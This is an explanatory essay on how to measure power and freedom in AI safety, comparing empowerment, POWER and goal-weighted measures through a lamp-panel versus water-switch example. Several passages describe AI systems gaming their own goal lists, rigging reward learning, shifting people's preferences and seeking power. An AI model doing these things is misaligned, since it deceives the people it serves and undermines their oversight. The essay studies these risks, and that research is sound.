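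Yang and colleagues tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used another set of 110 layouts. An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

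Adding people's bits together takes the bystander into account, but an assistant could still raise the town's total by disconnecting the water switch to give the lamp operator two more lamps.

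## Should more important options count for more?

Long before anyone measured power in bits, political philosophers and economists who wanted to say how free a person is overall had to decide whether a trivial freedom should count as much as a vital one.

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture on liberty shaped much of the debate. The European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes his remark that the average Swede of the time was "a good deal freer" than the average citizen of Spain or Albania. Berlin thought a person's freedom depended partly on how many possibilities were open to them, how hard each was to realise, and how important each was in their plan of life. He gave no rule for combining the number of possibilities with their importance.

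### Traffic lights and churches

Charles Taylor, in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979, reprinted in 1985), argued that counting restrictions without weighing their importance gives absurd results. He imagines someone defending communist Albania as a freer country than Britain. Albania had abolished religion, but its capital probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than London. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, mostly once a week, while nearly everyone had to stop for traffic every day. If we only count restricted acts, London's traffic lights outweigh Albania's ban on religion, and Albania counts as the freer country.

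Taylor argues that we judge restrictions by the purposes they block. A red light delays a driver for a minute but blocks nothing the driver cares much about, whereas a ban on worship blocks something that many people regard as central to their lives. The traffic-light example doesn't depend on his further claim that people can be wrong about which of their own purposes matter most, which leads towards an idea of freedom as self-mastery.

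Ian Carter, a political philosopher who wrote a book on measuring freedom, agrees that importance matters but denies that it affects *how much* freedom someone has. *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021) starts from the idea that liberals value freedom as such, as well as the freedom to do particular things. If they do, having more freedom must be worth something whatever it is used for. To know whether someone has more, we need to measure its extent without including the value of each option. Otherwise we'd only be adding up the values of worship, travel and so on, and the word "freedom" would add nothing.

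The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka accept that last point and conclude that we should stop talking about overall freedom and ask which particular liberties people need, and why. Carter thinks they conclude this too quickly, because they considered only measures based on value. He thinks a measure weighted by importance is useful, but that it measures what someone's freedom is worth in terms of other things. We can then say that the freedom to worship is worth far more than the freedom to drive through a junction without stopping, and treat the extent of freedom in each country separately.

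Even with that separation, Albania could still come first on extent, depending on how we count. Carter doesn't count restricted acts one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that on Carter's view, a law backed by punishment leaves people physically able to break it but removes combinations of actions. For example, someone can still worship where it is banned, but can't worship and then do the things prison would prevent.

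Counting combinations of choices across days can make a ban look much more severe. Suppose a person chooses among ten activities each day, one of which is worship. If they worship, the police imprison them from the next day onwards, leaving them one possible activity a day. Over 30 days, the person has 10³⁰ possible histories without the ban, and the ban removes about 95 percent of them. A red light that delays the same person by a minute removes a far smaller share.

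But a ban on whistling with the same penalty would remove the same 95 percent. Counting combinations may well rank Britain above Albania, which also punished people for trying to leave the country, but it would do so because of how many things Albanians could no longer do. Taylor's complaint was about religion in particular, and the new count, like the old one, gives religion no special weight.

Matthew Kramer proposed a compromise that measures the physical extent of the actions open to someone, then multiplies it by factors for their importance. Carter objects that these multipliers still depend on the value of being free to do one specific thing rather than another, so the result mixes two quantities that we should keep apart. The economist Robert Sugden argued separately that any way of measuring actions depends on some evaluative perspective. Carter concedes that this may be true. But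 a measure can be free of ethical terms even if people chose it for ethical reasons. The number of lamp patterns is such a measure, though someone had to decide to count all 1,024 patterns as different outcomes, perhaps because the differences mattered to them.

### A theorem about counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, gave counting its best-known formal support. They rank *menus*, meaning sets of options from which a person can choose one, and show that three plausible axioms leave only one possible ranking. In words, the axioms are:

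- *No choice*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
- *Some choice*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They also assume that if one menu offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third. The axioms imply that every pair of menus can be ranked, so this isn't a separate assumption.

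We can see how the proof works by comparing the water switch with a panel that has only a few patterns. By the no-choice axiom, a menu containing only "safe water" offers the same freedom as one containing only "pattern 1". Add "unsafe water" to both, and by independence they still tie:

{safe, unsafe} ties with {pattern 1, unsafe}.

The no-choice axiom also makes "unsafe water" alone tie with "pattern 2" alone. Add "pattern 1" to both, and

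{pattern 1, unsafe} ties with {pattern 1, pattern 2}.

Together, the two lines imply that the water switch ties with a two-pattern panel. By the some-choice axiom, patterns 1 and 3 together offer more freedom than pattern 1 alone. Adding pattern 2 to both menus preserves this ranking, so three patterns offer more freedom than two. Three lamp patterns therefore offer more freedom than control of the town's water, and 1,024 patterns offer more still. The same steps work for any menus, so menus are always ranked by their number of options.

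Empowerment ranks the two devices the same way when each action has only one possible result. But the theorem fixes only the order. Ranking menus by *N* or by log₂ *N* satisfies the axioms equally well, so the axioms don't determine whether the panel offers 512 times as much freedom as the switch or only ten times as much.

### The axiom that excludes importance

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens two of the axioms to find out whether the remaining one matters most. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, instead of always increasing it, two rankings are possible, the count and one that treats all menus as equal. If we also drop the part of independence about removing a shared option, we get a family of capped counts, in which extra options stop mattering once a menu reaches a certain size. With a cap of two, the lamp panel and the water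 switch tie. With a higher cap, the panel ranks higher. None of these rankings puts the switch above the panel.

To give more weight to important options, we have to give up the no-choice axiom, which treats all single-option sets as equal because someone with one option has no choice, whatever that option is. Together with independence, this seemingly harmless axiom makes every option interchangeable with every other. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power applies a similar neutrality requirement to goals.

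Carter argues that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. The no-choice axiom seems to me a good example. A prisoner who may only sit in a cell and a traveller who may only board a particular train both lack choice, so the axiom is nearly true by definition if it is a claim about choice. It is much less obvious that the two are equally free.

Independence also has a problem, which Pattanaik and Xu recognised. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car. If we give each of them a red car as well, independence requires that they remain equally free, although the first now has two quite different ways to travel and the second has only a choice of colours. Later researchers have therefore tried to measure the diversity of options. A diversity measure could rank the switch above the panel if it treated the lamp patterns as near-duplicates.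 It still wouldn't measure importance, since two options can be very different without either mattering to anyone.

### Good options and bad ones

Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options because the count ignores what people have reason to want. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, one menu contains options called "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another contains "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Everyone prefers each option on the first menu to each option on the second. By the count, both menus offer the same freedom, and the second would offer more if it had one more miserable option.

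Defenders of counting can reply that Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the intrinsic value of having a choice, whatever use the person makes of it. Foster adds that a count is about the best we can do if we know only how many options there are. But we usually know a good deal about what people prefer, and Foster says supporters of the no-choice axiom need to explain why we should ignore that information.

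The most direct alternative ranks each menu by its best option, as economists normally do. This overcorrects by giving no weight to options a person wouldn't choose. A resident who wants safe water would count as equally free with the switch or with a guaranteed safe supply and no switch, because they would never choose unsafe water.

Other rankings combine quality with quantity. One says a menu offers more freedom only if it has at least as many options *and* its best option is at least as good. Foster reports that with five options ranked by preference, this rule leaves only about 10 percent of comparisons undecided. These are the cases where the shorter menu has the better top option, and they are also the ones people disagree about. Sen proposed a stricter rule that matches options one by one in order of quality, and it leaves about 15 percent undecided.

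A more promising reply is to consult several sets of preferences at once. Under Foster's *effective freedom* ranking, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option according to every set of preferences on a list. The list might contain all the preferences the person could turn out to have or, in a version Pattanaik and Xu developed in 1998, those a reasonable person in the same position might have. A menu with one great option then beats a menu of any number of dismal ones if the great option is better according to every set of preferences on the list. Having several good options also matters, because different preferences may favour different ones.

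When two menus remain unranked, Foster suggests counting the options each one effectively includes. A menu effectively includes an option if it offers something at least as good under every set of preferences on the list. This count ranks menus by their best option when the list has only one set of preferences, and it matches Pattanaik and Xu's plain count when the list has every possible set.

In the town example, suppose every reasonable person prefers any state with safe water to any state with unsafe water, but people may rank the lamp patterns however they like. Surprisingly, when the lamp operator has no control over the water, the method's score depends on what happens to it.

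| What the person controls | States they can choose | States effectively included |
|---|---|---|
| The water, with the lamps dark | 2 | 1,025 |
| The lamps, with the water unsafe | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| The lamps, with the water safe | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The switch's 1,025 consists of the state with safe water and dark lamps, plus all 1,024 states with unsafe water, because everyone prefers the first to any of the others. The switch therefore scores higher than the panel if the lamp operator is stuck with unsafe water, but the panel scores much higher if someone else keeps the water safe. This makes sense as a judgement about which position is better for the person in it, since someone who has safe water and controls the lamps gains little from being able to make the water unsafe.

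### Not knowing what you will want

The economist David Kreps, in a 1979 paper on the preference for flexibility, gave a different account of why people want options they may never use. A person chooses a menu now and an option from it later, when their tastes may have changed. Kreps proved that if someone's ranking of menus meets certain consistency conditions, they act as though they had a list of possible future tastes and gave each menu the value

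*V*(menu) = Σ (value of the menu's best option under each future taste).

One condition is that adding options to a menu never makes it worse. Another is that options that add no value to a menu still add none after the menu grows.

Kenneth Arrow later used this approach to measure freedom, with an explicit probability for each taste. Foster illustrates it with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who is equally likely to want dancing or fights. A dance film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second. A fight film is worth −3 in the first and 3 in the second, and a balanced film is worth 0 in either. Any one film alone has an average value of 0. With both the dance film and the fight film, she can pick whichever suits her mood, so the menu is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Adding the balanced film leaves the value at 4, because she would never choose it. A menu of the dance film and the balanced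 film is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Counting the films would give the three-film menu the highest score and treat all the two-film menus as equal.

Kreps's account reflects importance through how much the person would gain in each case. Someone who pays extra for a building with a second fire exit may think a fire is quite likely, or very unlikely but terrible. We can't tell which from their choice of building, because doubling the probability and halving the loss leaves the value of the exit unchanged. Turner's POWER averages over goals in much the same way, and the researcher supplies the probabilities.

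Arrow's measure reduces to a plain count of options if every possible order of preference is equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats. Foster takes this as a sign that counting rests on unrealistic assumptions. Few people think they are as likely to want poisoned water tomorrow as clean water. A person who is certain to want clean water gains nothing, in Kreps's sense, from also having the option of poisoned water.

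### Power over other people

The residents would see the switch differently. They don't know what the operator will want, and they have to live with the result either way. An option that is worthless to the person who holds it can still make that person powerful in everyone else's eyes, so theories of social power have to account for the people affected as well as the person choosing.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argues that people affect one another constantly and in countless ways, so a concept of power has to pick out the significant effects. Lukes counts effects as significant when they are contrary to people's interests. Since people disagree about what their interests are, they will also disagree about who has power, and Lukes accepts that this makes the concept evaluative. Because significance is part of the definition, a count of trivial effects wouldn't measure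 power at all. On this view, the water operator clearly has power over the town, while the lamp operator has hardly any unless the lamps keep people awake.

Alvin Goldman, in *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972), begins with control over a single issue. Roughly, a person has power over whether something happens if it would happen if they wanted it and wouldn't happen if they wanted the opposite. Both operators pass this test, which doesn't depend on the issue's importance. Goldman brings in importance when comparing people's overall power. Control over an issue adds more if its outcome makes more difference to the people it affects, so control over many trivial issues need not outweigh control over one grave issue. Like Kramer's compromise about freedom, this approach establishes the facts about control before applying weights. It also has the same weakness, since two people who agree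 about who controls what can still disagree about the total.

In *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998), Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argue that there is another ambiguity in the study of voting, where researchers had used "power" to mean two things. *I-power* is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. A standard measure of it is the probability that the voter's choice decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. *P-power* is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winning side divides up, such as posts in a government. A common candidate for measuring it is the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the probability that the voter is the one who turns a coalition into a winning one when voters join in random order.

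In a committee of three under majority rule, each member decides the result when the other two split, which has a probability of one half. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if both others vote yes, so the probability falls to one quarter. Each member's share of a prize is one third under either rule. Switching from majority rule to unanimity therefore reduces each member's power if power is measured as influence, but not if it is measured as a share of the prize, and both calculations are right. Empowerment behaves more like influence in this case. It falls from 0.19 bits to 0.14 if we treat the result of the vote as the outcome and the other members' votes as coin tosses.

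Neither measure depends on which issues the committee decides. Felsenthal and Machover work from the voting rules alone, which suits someone designing a constitution before anyone knows what issues will arise. A committee that chooses lamp patterns and a board that manages the water supply give their members equal influence if they use the same rules. When the winners of a vote divide a prize, we can add the stakes by multiplying a member's share by the size of the prize. The winners of a vote on the water board don't divide the town's water among themselves, and a decision that poisons the water also harms those who voted against it. Influence therefore describes power on the water board better, and we have to look beyond the voting rules to judge how much that influence matters.

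Despite all these objections, a count of options can still measure something. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms are consistent with one another, and the lamp operator has more alternatives than the water operator. Carter can reasonably call that quantity the extent of a person's freedom, provided nobody mistakes it for the worth of that freedom. Taylor and Sen deny that it is what people value in being free, and Lukes would deny that it is what they fear in someone else's power. No further axiom about menus could settle that disagreement, because it is about what we want to measure.

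## Who sets the weights if goals are weighted?

Anyone who measures power by what people can achieve has to decide how much each goal counts. Heitzig and Potham start from the simplest answer: list many goals a person might have and count them equally. They introduced an early form of their measure, individual power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and derived it from axioms a year later.

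A goal in their framework is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as every state with safe water. The person's *goal-attainment capability* for that goal is the probability of reaching it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. It equals 1 in states where the goal is already met, and elsewhere it equals the discount factor γ times the average capability over the possible next states. The calculation uses a model of how someone with that goal would behave, including habits and mistakes. If the water is unsafe today, the switch works reliably and γ = 0.9, a competent operator's capability for safe water is 0.9.

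Individual power combines these capabilities:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where *C*(*g*) is the capability for goal *g*, the sum runs over every goal on the list, and ζ is greater than 1. The examples below ignore delay, so a person who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits.

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula by adding requirements in stages. They first require *neutrality*, meaning that the score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. The score must also rise whenever any capability rises, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the score is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.

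The remaining axioms determine the shape of that sum:

- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so such a goal contributes zero.
- Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster than the capability itself.
- Delaying every goal equally never changes a ranking. Together with the previous axioms, this forces each term to be a power of the capability, with an exponent above 1.
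- Power over two unrelated parts of life adds up, which requires the logarithm. Someone with both the panel and the switch has 10 + 1 = 11 bits.

The second of these is more controversial than it looks, because it implies that someone with a 90 percent chance of attaining one goal and a 10 percent chance of attaining another has more power than someone with a 50 percent chance of attaining each. That is hard to accept if the 90 percent chance is of producing a lamp pattern and the 10 percent chance is of getting safe water.

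The axioms don't fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2. Suppose exactly one of *k* goals will come about. A person who can choose the goal scores log₂ *k* bits. If each goal has probability 1/*k* whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. Heitzig and Potham treat this second case as the opposite of full control, with chance holding all the power, and only ζ = 2 makes the two scores equal in size and opposite in sign.

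### Unreliable control and long menus

The exponent makes unreliable control count for less. Suppose one valve sends clean water to either the north or the south of the town, as its operator chooses. A second valve has one setting that sends water north or south with equal probability, and another that sends it east or west with equal probability. Both valves have one bit of empowerment, because the two settings of each never lead to the same outcome. If supplying each district is a separate goal and ζ = 2, individual power is one bit for the first valve but zero for the second, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

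The same exponent is why individual power can fall when a person who makes mistakes gets more options. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best number of options is

*k* ≈ (*e*^β − 1) / (ζ − 1),

where β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the intended option as any other given one, and with ζ = 2 the best menu has about 19 options. If ζ were 1, a longer menu would always score higher.

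This person has 2.40 bits with 19 options, 0.86 bits with the water switch and −1.40 bits with a menu of 1,024 lamp patterns. The switch therefore scores higher than the lamp panel, but its score doesn't depend on what it controls, since a single decorative lamp would also score 0.86 bits. The ranking reverses if the operator sets the ten lamps one at a time, with the same reliability for each, because each lamp then adds 0.86 bits and the panel scores 8.6.

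### What neutrality leaves out

Because neutrality treats all goals alike, the ranking of operators who never make mistakes depends on the list of goals, or *goal family*. Suppose each of the town's 2,048 states is a separate goal. The lamp operator can attain 1,024 of them and the water operator can attain two, so the panel scores ten bits and the switch one, as with empowerment.

Now suppose the family contains only two goals, safe water and unsafe water, regardless of what the lamps show. The switch still scores one bit, but the panel scores zero. A third family could distinguish lamp patterns only when the water is safe. The panel would score ten bits in a town with safe water and zero in a town with unsafe water. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal, and all three families meet that condition.

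Importance can also enter through the number of people affected. To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with least power. Take a town of 1,000 residents with ten bits each, and set ξ to 1. Giving one of them a lamp panel worth another ten bits raises *P* by only 0.0014 bits. If unsafe water costs every resident a single bit, *P* falls by a whole bit. An AI system that maximised this total would protect the water without any special weight for water goals. It would do so, however, only if the goal family included things that sick people cannot do. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that they have not studied one person's capability to affect other people's power, which is what makes the switch important.

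### Putting a prior over goals

Heitzig and Potham suggest a more direct remedy, replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each goal. They present it as a middle ground between their goal-neutral system and an assistant that learns what a particular person wants. The system would start with no information about what people want and update the prior as it observed them. Its designers could move it towards either extreme by changing how fast it learns and forgets.

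Suppose a resident wants safe water with probability *q*, and otherwise wants one of the 1,024 lamp patterns, all equally likely. The water is unsafe and the lamps are dark. The resident succeeds with probability 1 − *q* with the panel, and *q* + (1 − *q*)/1,024 with the switch. The (1 − *q*)/1,024 is the chance that the resident wants the lamps dark.

| Probability that the goal is safe water | Panel | Switch |
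|---|---|---|
| 1/1,025 (all goals equally likely) | −0.001 bits | −9.0 bits |
| 0.5 | −1.0 bits | −0.999 bits |
| 0.9 | −3.3 bits | −0.15 bits |

The scores are never positive because an average chance of success can't exceed 1, and log₂ 1 is zero. The switch ranks first once safe water is more than 1,023 times as likely to be the goal as any single lamp pattern. That threshold is reached when *q* is just under one half.

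Leaving out the prior is still a choice to weight all goals equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the plain sum is equivalent to treating all goals as equally likely and multiplying by the number of goals. For a fixed goal family, it therefore ranks situations as a uniform prior would.

The prior also makes the score depend on luck. If someone else already keeps the water safe, the lamp operator can attain every goal on this list and has the highest possible score, while the water operator stays at −0.15 bits when *q* = 0.9. These scores reasonably reflect whose prospects are better, but they are a poor guide to who controls the water.

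A prior also describes how likely a goal is, not how much it matters. A system that learned its prior by watching the town might see people change the lamps every evening and almost never touch the water switch, because the switch is already in the right position. If it concluded that one goal in a hundred concerned water, it would rank the panel first. Its designers could raise the weight of water to reflect its importance, but the weight would no longer be a prediction about what people want.

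### Not knowing which utility function people will choose

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* handles importance differently, by averaging over utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so an outcome can be slightly or enormously better than another, where one of Heitzig and Potham's goals is simply met or unmet. The proposed score is

Σ *p*(*U*) × (expected value of *U* if people try to maximise *U*),

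where *p*(*U*) is the probability that people will eventually settle on the utility function *U*. An outcome close to the best one earns nearly full credit.

This is different from maximising the average of the utility functions, because people expect to learn more about what they want. Suppose a festival committee is equally likely to want lamp pattern 1 or pattern 2, and will decide tomorrow. An electrician could permanently wire in either pattern today, which would be worth 1 if the committee wanted that pattern and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A compromise pattern would be worth 0.6 in either case. If waiting a day reduces the value by a tenth, waiting and then wiring in the chosen pattern is worth 0.9. If the committee were never going to decide, the electrician should wire in the compromise today. The proposal includes a puzzle game in which some boxes hide their colour for the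 first two steps. A trained agent learned to wait for the colour before pushing such a box somewhere it couldn't be retrieved.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves a similar trade-off for an agent that must act before it learns its true reward function. The agent's best plan balances the average reward it collects while waiting against its POWER when it learns that function. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) adds a third consideration, since the agent's actions can also help it learn the true reward.

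### Utility functions have no common scale

Averaging utilities can account for the switch's importance only if the utilities are on a common scale. Suppose the eventual utility function is equally likely to be the resident's, which assigns 1 to each day of safe water, or the architect's, which assigns 1 to each day of one particular lamp pattern, and neither wish is met today. The panel and the switch each score 0.5 a day. Writing the architect's utility as 1,000 a day instead of 1 raises the panel's score to 500 a day.

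*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) explains that both versions represent the same preferences. We therefore can't choose between them from the preferences alone. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares ways to put utilities on one scale by equalizing some statistical property across them. To apply these methods to the town, we can treat its 2,048 states as equally weighted options. The resident likes half of them, and the architect likes one in 1,024. The table shows the gap in utility between each person's best and worst states after rescaling.

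| Property set to 1 for both people | Resident's stakes | Architect's stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 2 | 1.001 |
| Variance | 2 | 32 |
| Average difference between two options | 2 | about 512 |
| Average minus worst | 2 | 1,024 |

The method in the second row makes the resident's goal twice as important as the architect's, and the last makes the architect's about 500 times as important as the resident's. The paper tentatively favours equal variance, on the grounds that it best gives every person or moral theory an "equal say". In the town, equal variance gives the architect 16 times the resident's stakes, because the architect cares about something rare. The gap might be smaller under the paper's preferred version of this method, which averages over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by likelihood.

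*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on the same research, is more favourable to equalising the gap between best and worst. The main advantage of this method is that duplicate options make no difference. If someone splits "safe water" into nine grades that nobody cares to distinguish, nine tenths of the town's states are safe instead of half. Equalising variance then raises the resident's stakes from 2 to 3.3, while equalising the gap leaves them at 1. Amartya Sen had objected that equalising the gap only looks fair, since other rules are just as symmetrical. The post also raises the concern that the method gives weight to the worst possible outcome, which someone could exploit by threatening to bring it about.

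Another approach is to find a common unit. A commenter on the post suggests making an extra dollar equally valuable under every utility function, though another points out that this could give strange answers for theories in which dollars don't matter. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that utilities are comparable exactly when we can express them in a common unit, and that existing approaches differ because they use different units. On this account, someone must choose the unit before a measure of power based on utilities can compare the panel with the switch.

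Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by using probabilities. Every capability lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by claiming an enormous utility. But this works by giving every goal the same value when fully attained. Safe water and lamp pattern 713 each count as 1, so the architect can't inflate the value of the lamps, but the residents can't say that water matters more either.

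### Choosing a convenient goal family

A system that maximises a goal-based measure may be able to raise its score by changing the goals. Under individual power, adding any goal the person has some chance of attaining raises the score, and adding an unattainable one doesn't lower it. A system that could edit its own list would gain by splitting "the lamps look nice" into 1,024 goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and a kind of wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot maximising capabilities can game its choice of goals, and say they examine this failure and a possible repair in a companion manuscript.

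Heitzig and Potham propose making every possible state a goal, so that neither the system nor its designers can leave out inconvenient goals. In the town, this family of goals gives the panel ten bits and the switch one. It also makes the score depend on how finely the model describes the world. If an engineer starts recording whether each of the ten bulbs is warm or cool white, and the operator can choose, the panel gains another ten bits even if no resident can see the difference. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had rejected a similar family as too specific in complex environments, partly because its scores would behave badly as the model became more detailed.

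### Changing what people want

Even with a fixed list of goals, a system that learned its prior could gain by influencing which goals people hold. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an agent has a reason to manipulate what it learns if it will learn new values but acts on its current ones.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child will adopt whatever goal the parent names, and succeeding as a banker earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 for a doctor. If the child knows that one parent will say "banker" and the other "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which goal it can expect to learn.

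Preventing rigging is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process isn't riggable. The agent still benefits from the swap, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the agent only discovers facts about the world that already determine the right goal.

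Uninfluenceable learning works well if people's goals are settled and the system only has to discover them. It is harder to apply when people work out what they want partly by talking to the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on recommender systems, which can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change, and finds that each one either makes the system impractically cautious or may allow undesirable influence.

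*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* acknowledges the problem and suggests limiting how fast the probabilities can change, perhaps to a certain number of bits a year. Whether this works depends on how we count the bits. Suppose a system gradually shifts the town from a 90 percent chance of caring about water to 50 percent. By relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the whole shift is 0.74 bits. If we instead measure the change each day and add up the results over a year, the total is less than 0.002 bits, because relative entropy is disproportionately small for very small changes.

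*Constructive Alignment* (2026) avoids that loophole by comparing people's preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention by the system. Someone still has to choose the baseline and estimate what would have happened under it. The 2023 proposal considers a similar comparison with a world without AI and calls it infeasible. A limit on speed can also block justified changes, since the town's priorities should change overnight if engineers find lead in the pipes.

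### Learned weights and the people who supply them

Learning the weights also brings back a problem Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid. They chose not to rely on people's actual goals because those goals change, are hard to predict with certainty and can't be identified from behaviour alone. A resident who leaves the water switch alone might want safe water, might not care or might not know the switch exists. The more heavily a system relies on a learned prior, the more its measure of power depends on interpreting such cases correctly.

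Heitzig and Potham reply that measuring individual power requires only a list of possible goals. They expect designers to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so the system would need no data on any particular person's goals. It would still need information on how people with each goal behave. The list would also still determine how many lamp goals there are for each water goal.

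*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* offers a different safeguard. It recommends a diverse set of utility functions with nearly equal probabilities, at least for now, and suggests letting all willing people or groups submit their own. In the town, equal weight for every state favours the panel, but equal weight for every resident favours the switch if most of them submit utility functions about safe water. The paper predicts that some people will misstate their preferences to gain influence, and aims to make lying do them more harm than good. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no reasonable way of combining utility functions entirely removes the incentive to lie, unless one function decides everything.

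## Which verdict matches what safety researchers mean by power?

We have to decide what a measure of power is for before choosing its goals and weights. AI safety researchers use the word "power" for several purposes, and the purpose determines whether the lamp panel or the water switch should rank first.

### Five definitions

Much of the discussion goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that some things are useful to agents "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (a *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake). Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom said little about power itself, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that most of the usual examples, such as survival, resources and better reasoning, are forms of it.

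Turner and colleagues also start from goals and define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and suggests thinking of it as the number of "options" an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. But Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power over people in "high-impact ways", with a trillion dollars of damage as a rough threshold.

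Tarsney defines power as "the ability to influence outcomes in the world", and counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write about the power people could lose as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. They count people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" as disempowered.

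| | Number of options | Range of goals | Importance of outcomes | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | Yes | No | No |
| Turner and colleagues | In the theorems | Yes | Only through the reward distribution | No |
| Carlsmith | Yes | Yes | In the argument about risk | In the argument about risk |
| Tarsney | Yes, as a range of outcomes | No | No | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No | Implied by "meaningfully" | Yes |

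None of these definitions measures power in bits. Tarsney's comes closest. It leaves out the importance of outcomes because Tarsney wants to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals are unknown, and a measure that depended on those goals would be no help. Other researchers want to judge how dangerous an AI's position is to people, or how much control people still have, and for that a measure has to include what people care about.

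### Predicting what an AI would seek

Suppose an AI can permanently take over either the panel or the switch, and nobody knows anything about its goals. Tarsney models this kind of ignorance with randomly generated agents, which are no more likely to favour one outcome than another. As with the newcomer choosing between the two jobs, the AI's single favourite among the 1,026 outcomes will almost certainly be a lamp pattern. Empowerment correctly predicts that the AI will take the panel, and so does POWER if it treats all outcomes alike. The residents' need for safe water doesn't affect this prediction, because it depends on the AI's goals.

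Tarsney proves several results of this kind. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If a position expands the range of possible outcomes in every direction, as extra money might, practically every agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk to get it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even simple results can show when an agent would take risks for power, and can help explain why staying alive and gathering information are useful for so many goals.

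These results don't cover every choice. Suppose a town chooses its lamp display by lottery, with one ticket for each of four patterns. One official can remove a pattern from the draw, leaving the other three with a chance of one third each. Another can add two tickets for one pattern, giving it a chance of one half and the others one sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one pattern would prefer the first job, because it could rule that pattern out. An agent that likes only one pattern would prefer the second, because it could raise that pattern's chance to one half instead of one third.

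Relabelling the patterns doesn't help, because both officials can target any pattern they like. Tarsney uses a pair of positions like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions always predicts which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, because that depends on whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

Empowerment ranks the two jobs anyway, giving 0.42 bits to removing a pattern and 0.21 to adding tickets, but we can't predict from this which job an unknown agent would take. POWER gives both jobs 0.6 if the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other reward distributions would favour one job or the other, but we would need to know something about the agent's goals to choose among them. Tarsney concludes that any measure of power built without such information will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents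 choose.

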